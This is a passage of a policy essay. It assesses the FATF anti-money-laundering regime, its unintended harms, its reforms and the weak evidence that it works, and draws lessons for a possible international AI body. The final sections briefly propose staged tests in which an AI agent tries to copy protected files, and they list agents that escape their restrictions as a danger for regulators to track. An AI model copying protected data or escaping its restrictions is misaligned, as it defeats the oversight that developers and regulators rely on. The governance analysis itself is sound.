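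### Closed accounts and missing documents

The FATF has reviewed the harm that its standards, or governments' misuse of them, might be causing. Its *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) says that de-risking has made it harder for charities and money-transfer firms to get bank services. When a bank closes the account of a firm that migrants use to send wages home, their families may have to pay more or turn to unregulated channels. The FATF found that small economies and conflict zones tend to suffer most, but that the data on the size of the problem were unclear.

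The FATF concluded that low profit on the accounts, rather than rules against money laundering, is the main reason banks drop customers. But the two causes overlap, as they did for the New York bank whose extra checks on Tarvia's payments cost as much as the account earned. The FATF acknowledges that compliance costs can directly reduce profits, so its finding is weaker evidence than it first appears that its rules are not to blame.

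Evidence from individual countries is thin, and U4 warns that much of it comes from media reports. After the FATF grey-listed Vanuatu, Australian and American banks closed accounts there, according to a 2021 article by Tabisal. Vanuatu's parliament quickly passed the laws the FATF wanted, and the country's banks and exporters reportedly ended up under tighter rules than Australia's. The article doesn't say how many accounts the banks closed or how many they would have closed anyway.

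When the FATF blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022, Chau and Oo predicted that ordinary people would suffer more than the military regime. They expected foreign charities to cut funding for local groups because of the extra checks. A business analyst in Myanmar said that Burmese people abroad would find it harder to open or keep a bank account. These were forecasts, but the FATF takes the risk seriously. It repeated its request to protect aid and remittances to Myanmar at all three plenaries in 2026, according to Finanssivalvonta.

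Identity checks can exclude people whom no bank suspects of anything. A Tarvian market trader whose birth nobody registered may have no document to show a bank. The FATF recognised in 2008 that its standards "presume a level of formality in the economy" that many poor countries lack. Its 2021 synopsis also lists causes of exclusion that the FATF doesn't control, such as poverty, the price of accounts and distrust of banks. The synopsis doesn't estimate how many people the rules themselves exclude.

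Automated monitoring may make mistakes harder to correct. In *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026) warn that AI systems trained on biased data could flag some groups and regions disproportionately. Banks often can't fully explain why such a system flagged a customer, and rules against tipping off suspects limit what they may say. A migrant worker may therefore lose an account without learning why, and so have no way to challenge the decision.

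### Governments that misuse Recommendation 8

Recommendation 8 tells countries to protect non-profit organisations from being used to finance terrorism. It also gives governments a pretext to inspect the accounts of non-profits that criticise them. According to the FATF's synopsis, some countries restrict charities in the name of "FATF compliance", in some cases intentionally. The reported measures include intrusive supervision, limits on funding and bank accounts, and forced closure or expulsion.

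According to the synopsis, governments have allegedly used problems that the FATF found in an evaluation or during the listing process as a pretext for abusive laws. The FATF's evaluation reports largely left out possible abuses, even when credible sources had widely reported them. Assessors also didn't consistently ask whether a country's controls disrupted legitimate charity work. Governments therefore risked a bad rating for supervising charities too little, with hardly any penalty for supervising them too much.

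The worst abusers of financial-crime rules are autocratic governments that want to keep up a pretence of democracy, Stephen Reimer of RUSI told The Economist. The Economist's *How strongmen abuse tools for fighting financial crime* adds that the standards are vague enough to allow harsh measures based on mere suspicion. The harm extends beyond political critics. Just Security's *Rethinking Risk* reports that the rules have hampered work ranging from humanitarian aid to preventing conflict in local communities.

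RUSI's *Good Intentions* criticised the FATF for briefing civil society groups on the review without publishing it. The FATF then released a six-page synopsis of a longer report. The synopsis does not name the offending governments, which makes its findings hard to check and spares those governments the bad publicity that the FATF uses against countries with weak controls.

### What four reforms changed

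The FATF has since responded to several of these complaints.

| Complaint | Reform | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments use Recommendation 8 to suppress charities | Revised standard and guidance, November 2023 | The wording of the rule |
| Most countries have no seat | Guest seats, since October 2024 | Eight jurisdictions have gained a temporary voice |
| Regional bodies check compliance more than they shape policy | Global Strategy Group, June 2026 | Their chairs advise the FATF together |
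| Sanctions hold up humanitarian aid | Exemption in Recommendation 6, June 2026 | What countries must allow under their sanctions laws |

In its 2023 revision, the FATF tells countries to keep their controls on charities targeted and proportionate. It had already tried this in 2016, when it narrowed the range of charities that governments should supervise, but the abuses continued, so better wording is unlikely to be enough. According to the FATF's *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*, assessors now also meet civil society groups, and charities can submit evidence. These changes could matter more than the new text if assessors use the evidence to lower a government's rating. The FATF has also been working on procedures for responding to abuse of its standards.

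Under the FATF's guest initiative, a country attends three plenaries over a year in its own name. According to CFATF, the Caribbean regional body, the aim is to give more of a voice to regions with few or no FATF members (*The Cayman Islands participates in first FATF Regional Bodies’ Guest Initiative*, 2024). The Cayman Islands and Senegal were the first guests, followed by Kenya, Jamaica and Nigeria. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand took their seats in October 2026 (O’Donoghue, *FATF adds Barbados, Namibia and Thailand to its ‘Guest Initiative’*, 2026).

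Kenya was on the grey list while it was a guest, so members could hear about the effects of a listing from a country experiencing them. But guests attend only the open sessions, and decisions require consensus only among members, so a guest can't block one. The scheme also takes only about three guests a year, so it would need more than 50 years to give every jurisdiction outside the membership a turn.

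The Global Strategy Group brings the chairs of the regional bodies together under the FATF's president. The FATF says the group first met on 15 June 2026 and can only advise. But it is permanent, so the chairs can return to a subject that members would rather avoid. If they raised the treatment of property, for example, and the FATF later changed its standards, the group would have given developing countries some of the influence they sought in Bangkok.

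The humanitarian exemption is the most concrete of the four reforms. Suppose a charity wants to deliver food to a town controlled by a group on the UN's terrorism sanctions list. Its payments for trucks and fuel might benefit the group, so a bank might refuse them. Recommendation 6 now requires that sanctions not block the money and goods needed for humanitarian aid and basic needs. The FATF was matching an exemption the Security Council had already created, but the change still matters because assessors check countries' laws against the FATF's text. It doesn't oblige banks to accept charities as customers, and a bank can still close a charity's account if it finds the account unprofitable.

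The FATF has also admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion as an observer. The Alliance is a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies. Its members know which identity checks keep people out of banks, so they could provide useful evidence on how the 2025 rule on simplified checks is working.

These reforms leave Tarvia with nowhere to appeal. Chase, Keatinge and Reimer of RUSI have proposed an ombuds office to investigate grievances. Even if it could only publish its findings, members would have to defend a doubtful listing in public. The FACTI Panel, which studied financial integrity and development, went further in 2021 and proposed a formal intergovernmental body in which groups of non-member countries would be represented. Tarvia would share a seat, and the body would not need 200 separate delegations, but current members would have to give up some control.

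The reforms also don't settle the complaint that the FATF is hardest on weak countries. After it grey-listed Morocco in 2021, local experts asked why Luxembourg was not on the list. *Do things fall apart*, a chapter on the politics of listing, argues that the lists carry implicit biases and that international institutions should give them less weight. The FATF's 2024 listing criteria spare some poor countries, but according to *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Tom Keatinge also wants stricter standards for the financial centres that handle much of the world's dirty money. Without those standards, fewer poor countries would suffer from a listing, but the rich centres would face no more pressure.

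### Countries that use AI but don't build it

Under an AI regime, most countries would be in Tarvia's position, with hospitals, schools and banks that use models built elsewhere. Their case for a say in the rules would be even stronger than it is at the FATF. Tarvia's badly run company register helps criminals hide money from other countries, so those countries can fairly demand changes. But most of the risk from frontier AI comes from the countries that build the models, and Tarvia is more likely to be a victim than a cause. Expensive duties should therefore fall mainly on countries with frontier developers or very large data centres.

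User countries also have information that developers need. If a model gives wrong drug doses in Tarvian, a nurse in Tarvia will probably notice before an engineer in California does. An AI body that excluded such countries would write worse and less legitimate rules on reporting incidents.

Many developing regions have begun to set out what they want. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists an African Union strategy, an Arab strategy and code of ethics, guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and Latin American and Caribbean declarations issued in Santiago and Montevideo. It says these documents stress regional coordination and ethics and call for fair and inclusive global rules. An AI body could work through the regional groups behind these documents, as the FATF does through its regional bodies, but involve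 the groups before it writes the standards.

The World Internet Conference wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, which it thinks should include equal access to the technology. Its contributors include experts from Brazil, Sri Lanka and the Arab ICT Organization, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions. The Conference criticises export controls as attempts to gain strategic advantage, and China is their main target. Developing countries may well share the concern about access, but they should speak for themselves. Costa Rica's technology minister did so in 2026 by co-writing the call for a fund to help poorer countries attend the UN's AI talks.

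A body could include user countries without letting every government weaken every safety rule. The countries that host frontier developers could agree on how to test models, while the countries in each region could share a seat with the power to block new duties for user countries. Africa's seat could then block a rule requiring every health ministry to hire AI auditors, but not one requiring a developer to test for dangerous abilities.

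User countries would also need something in return for their work. The World Internet Conference points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with technical assistance. Countries trying to meet the FATF's standards can get help from the regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank, but the main reward for complying is not being listed. An AI body could offer Tarvia training for its regulators and chips for a research data centre. In exchange, Tarvia would report incidents and check who rented the chips. The reporting system would also help Tarvia's hospitals, so the government would be more likely to maintain it after the assessors left.

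Such a bargain could easily become another form of pressure. The United States controls much of the chip supply and could add conditions unrelated to safety. If Tarvia failed a review and lost access to medical models, its patients would suffer for its officials' mistakes, much as Chau and Oo feared people in Myanmar would. A government that wanted the chips badly enough might also pass whatever law the body asked for and then ignore it.

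Limiting what the body can withhold would reduce these dangers. Conditions make sense for large shipments of chips but make little sense for a hospital's chatbot subscription. A criminal could use a badly run data centre, or a thief could run a stolen model there. The body should also provide the training before the first review, so that it doesn't rate Tarvia on skills nobody there has had a chance to learn.

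Some governments would also use AI safety as a pretext, as they have used Recommendation 8. For example, a government could take a rule that cloud companies must identify customers who rent enormous amounts of computing power, and expand it to demand the name of everyone who asked a chatbot about the president. An AI body's assessors should therefore lower a country's rating for excessive controls from the first round of reviews.

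## Whether the regime has reduced money laundering

Nobody knows whether criminals launder less money because of the FATF. Most countries have passed the laws it asks for, but far fewer enforce them well. Even a country that does both might not reduce the worldwide total, for example if its launderers move to another country. To measure the FATF's effect, researchers would have to compare how much money criminals launder now with how much they would launder without its rules. They have only rough estimates of the first amount, and they can't observe the second.

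### How the UN estimated the total

Money laundering rarely has a victim who notices it and calls the police, so researchers have to infer its scale from indirect signs. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), UNODC reviewed about a dozen methods and found no reliable one. One method compares the cash in circulation with the amount that normal business should need, but the excess can also come from people hoarding dollars because they distrust their own currency. Another looks for goods traded at unusual prices, since a launderer can move money abroad by overpaying for imports. This method treats the highest and lowest 5% of prices as suspicious, so it flags 10% of trade even if every trader is honest.

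The FATF produced one of the first global estimates, for 1988. It put drug sales in the United States and Europe at $124 billion and assumed that about $85 billion of this was available for laundering. It also assumed that drugs accounted for a quarter of all laundered money, which gave a total of $340 billion, or 2% of world GDP. If it had assumed half, the total would have been 1%. Between 1996 and 2000 the FATF tried to find a more scientific basis for its estimate, but failed for lack of data. In 1998 the head of the IMF suggested a "consensus range" of 2-5% of world GDP without documenting a method, and researchers still cite that range.

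UNODC largely averaged existing estimates. The average for criminal income was 3.6% of world GDP, or $2.1 trillion in 2009. From estimates of laundering, it concluded that criminals had about 2.7% of GDP, or $1.6 trillion, available to launder through the financial system. Averaging reduces error only if the estimates err in different directions, and many of these shared a method. About a third of the estimates behind the 3.6% came from one economist, Friedrich Schneider, who applied the same model to successive years. Leaving out the highest estimate, 9.5%, would lower the average to about 3.3%.

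UNODC used US State Department data on 62 countries to work out how much of this money authorities seize. In 38 of those countries, authorities had seized a total of $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering, more than 80% of it in North America. That is about 0.2% of the $1.6 trillion. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap 2024), a study of the American system, reports estimates of up to 1.1%, the highest of which comes from Europol.

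The conclusion that authorities seize very little is much more reliable than the estimate of the total laundered. Even if criminals laundered only a tenth as much as UNODC thought, the share seized would still be about 2%. Authorities seize more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine. The comparison is somewhat unfair to financial investigators, because cocaine is illegal wherever an officer finds it, while a drug dealer's bank deposit looks like any other until somebody connects it to a crime.

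### Costs a hundred times the recoveries

The best-known attack on the system is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year complying with the rules, over a hundred times what the authorities recover. They also pay about $8 billion in penalties. Pol asks whether the real target of the laws is legitimate businesses.

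The cost estimate is plausible, though probably too high for money laundering alone. An industry survey cited by Judge and Kashyap put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. But banks use much of the same staff and software to comply with sanctions, so they would still have some of these costs without money-laundering rules. Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive".

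A bigger problem is that Pol judges the system as a business that ought to recover more money than it costs. The rules could be worth their cost if they prevent enough crime, even if they recover little money. If every dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the rules would cover their $300 billion cost by reducing criminal income by about 9%, from $3.3 trillion without them to $3 trillion with them. UNODC estimates that drug abuse costs society about twice what traffickers earn. If that were true of all crime, a reduction of less than 5% would be enough. Nobody has measured whether the rules prevent that much crime.

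Levi, Reuter and Halliday think that nobody can tell from the available data whether the regime has reduced money laundering. In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (2018), they find no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, either worldwide or in any one country, or of most of the serious harms the rules are meant to prevent. They don't conclude that the rules have no effect. Their position is easier to defend than Pol's, because a low seizure rate is consistent with both a useless system and one that deters a good deal of crime.

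Governments also haven't agreed on what the system is for. For *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers and prosecutors around the EU about its goal and got a range of answers besides reducing money laundering. A country that wants tax revenue and a country that wants to break up drug gangs could look at the same results and disagree about whether the rules work.

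Convictions are no better as a measure. As IFC Review's *A look at 20 years of anti money laundering* points out, a large number could mean that the police are catching many launderers or that the country has many to catch. The number also depends on what prosecutors choose to charge. Judge and Kashyap cite research by the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar, who found that US prosecutors in the 1990s often added laundering charges to low-level drug cases and obtained much longer sentences. Such convictions would count as successes in the statistics even if no major launderer went to prison.

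### Posing as a customer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the controls themselves. In an experiment that Pol cites, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous shell companies. Firms in rich countries were often laxer than those in tax havens. The smaller World Bank study of 2011 found much the same.

This is a strong way to test whether firms follow the rules. The firms believe they are dealing with a real customer, and the researchers can send similar requests to firms in every country, so the results don't depend on what officials tell an assessor. The findings are also evidence against the idea that the countries with the most influence at the FATF have the cleanest financial systems.

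But the experiment can't measure how much money criminals launder through the companies, and even a high refusal rate might not stop them. If nine firms in ten refused, a launderer who emailed ten of them would still have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that agreed.

Leaks provide another view of the same firms. In 2016 a newspaper obtained more than 11 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up companies for clients worldwide. According to Judge and Kashyap, governments in 24 jurisdictions have since recovered at least $1.36 billion in taxes and penalties. The leak proved that many people had hidden money despite decades of FATF rules. But it came from a single firm, so it can't show how common the practice was or whether it had declined.

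### Before and after an evaluation

Fracassi and colleagues used the FATF's evaluation timetable to look for effects on crime. The FATF fixes the timetable at the start of each round, so when a country is evaluated has little to do with whether its economy or crime rate is rising. They matched each country under evaluation with five similar countries that were not, and followed all six from two years before the report to four years after it.

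Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31% compared with the matched countries. Cases of corruption, bribery or fraud did not change measurably, nor did human trafficking or drug prices, overdoses and treatment.

The rise in cases is good evidence that an evaluation makes police and prosecutors more active, but weaker evidence that they get better at catching serious launderers. Assessors count cases, so a government has a reason to bring some easy ones.

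The lack of change in other crimes doesn't prove that the rules fail to prevent them, because better detection can hide a fall in crime. Suppose criminals in Tarvia commit 1,000 frauds a year and the police detect 100 of them. If new rules prevent 200 frauds a year and raise the detection rate from 10% to 12.5%, the police will still detect 100 of the remaining 800. Four years may also be too short for criminals to change their habits, and some may have moved their business to another country.

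Even with more data, the study couldn't measure the effect of the whole system, because the matched countries also have laws against money laundering and the FATF evaluates them in other years. Fracassi and colleagues instead measured the effect of one more round of pressure, which may be small even if the whole system prevents a lot of crime.

They found clearer effects on legal business. Over the four years after an evaluation, trade fell by about 4% on average and foreign direct investment rose by about 8%. Stricter checks probably slow trade more than investment because a bank has to examine every payment, whereas an investor who buys a factory goes through the checks once. Trade fell less with partners whose controls were stricter than the evaluated country's.

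Fracassi and colleagues also summarise a study of bank lending by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2020), which found that criminals deposited less money in banks after Colombia tightened enforcement. This is more direct evidence than any count of cases that the rules change criminals' behaviour. But the money may have gone into cash, property or foreign accounts instead, so laundering may not have fallen.

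Losing traffickers' deposits also hurt Colombia's honest businesses, because banks use deposits to make loans. If a bank lends 80 cents of every dollar deposited, losing $50 million of traffickers' money leaves $40 million less for its other customers. In the United States, Agca, Slutzky and Zeume (2023) found that strict rules shifted lending from small banks to large ones. A likely reason is that a large bank can spread the cost of a compliance department over more customers. This result helps estimate what the rules cost, but it doesn't show whether they reduced crime.

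### What seizure figures leave out

Judge and Kashyap argue that the amount seized can make a system look better or worse than it is. A weak system may seize large sums in a country with a lot of crime, while a system effective enough to deter criminals would seize almost nothing.

The rules can also hurt criminals by making laundering more expensive. Suppose professional launderers used to charge drug traffickers 10% and now charge 15% because the work has become riskier. On UNODC's estimate of $1.6 trillion, the extra 5% would cost their customers $80 billion a year, about 26 times as much as the authorities seized. The launderers would keep much of that money, so criminals as a group would lose less than $80 billion. But trafficking would pay less, which might deter some people from taking it up. Researchers would need data on launderers' fees over many years to test this.

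There is better evidence that the rules help investigators. A US government audit surveyed officials at six agencies that use banks' reports, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. It found that 72% had used the reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. The US tax service's criminal investigators said the main suspect had a related report on file in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years.

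These figures show that investigators use the reports, but not how many cases would have failed without them. Banks and other firms filed 3.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2022, compared with just over 60,000 in 1996, and they must also report every cash transaction above $10,000. Many suspects would therefore have a report on file even if that report contributed nothing to the case. To measure the benefit, an agency could compare similar investigations with and without access to the reports.

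Some benefits have little to do with laundering. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, banks could look for people under sanctions using the systems they had built to find launderers. By March 2023 the United States and its partners had frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the current system is clearly better than having none. The evidence from investigations and sanctions supports that conclusion, but the evidence on deterrence is much thinner and doesn't show that the benefits exceed the costs.

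### What an AI regime could measure

An AI body could start with an advantage over the FATF, because developers can log what their models do. But it would be misled if it measured progress by the number of incident reports alone. Norvane's developer reported two of its 14 incidents in two years. Suppose that after a reform it has ten incidents and reports them all. Reports would rise fivefold even though incidents had fallen by 29%. A government that judged its regulator by the number of reports would think the reform had failed, and a developer that expected to be judged this way would have a reason to hide incidents again.

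Regulators could get closer to the true number of AI incidents by copying the shell-company experiment. Testers could stage 20 incidents without warning a developer's staff, for instance by making an AI agent try to copy protected files. If the developer detected and reported 15 of them, it would probably be reporting about three-quarters of its real incidents too. Thirty reports of real incidents would then suggest a total of about 40.

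With only 20 tests, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 59, and staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones. The estimate would still be much better than any available for money laundering.

| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | Which kinds of failure occur | Better reporting looks like worse safety |
| Share of logged incidents that the developer reports | Whether the developer is open with its regulator | The developer may log less |
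| Share of staged incidents that the developer catches | Whether its controls work | Real incidents may be harder to detect |
| Estimated incidents per million uses | Whether systems are becoming more reliable | Total harm can rise as use grows |
| Catastrophes | Whether the worst outcome has occurred | Long quiet periods are likely even without good rules |

The effect of AI rules on catastrophes matters most and is the hardest to measure. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and good rules would halve it. The world would have a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years without the rules and a 95% chance with them, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the rules worked. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk of 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the risk stayed constant while the technology changed. With money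 laundering, better data could reveal a large change within a few years.

Near misses are more frequent and could be counted instead. If they were 10,000 times as common as catastrophes, the same rules would cut them from 100 a year to 50, and a regulator with reliable data would notice within a year. But this works only if near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. Better customer service software might halve the number of minor failures without making it harder to steal a frontier model. A regulator would have to track each danger separately, such as attempted thefts of model files or agents that escape their restrictions, and some dangers might produce no near misses before a catastrophe.

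An AI body could also plan its reviews so that researchers can learn from them. The FATF's timetable made the comparison by Fracassi and colleagues possible, but the FATF didn't design it for that purpose. An AI body could measure incident rates before its rules take effect and then choose at random which data centres to inspect first. If the inspected centres had fewer security failures a year later than those still waiting, the inspections would be the likely reason. The method would work less well for frontier developers, because there are too few for a reliable comparison, and delaying the inspection of a dangerous one for an experiment would be hard to justify.
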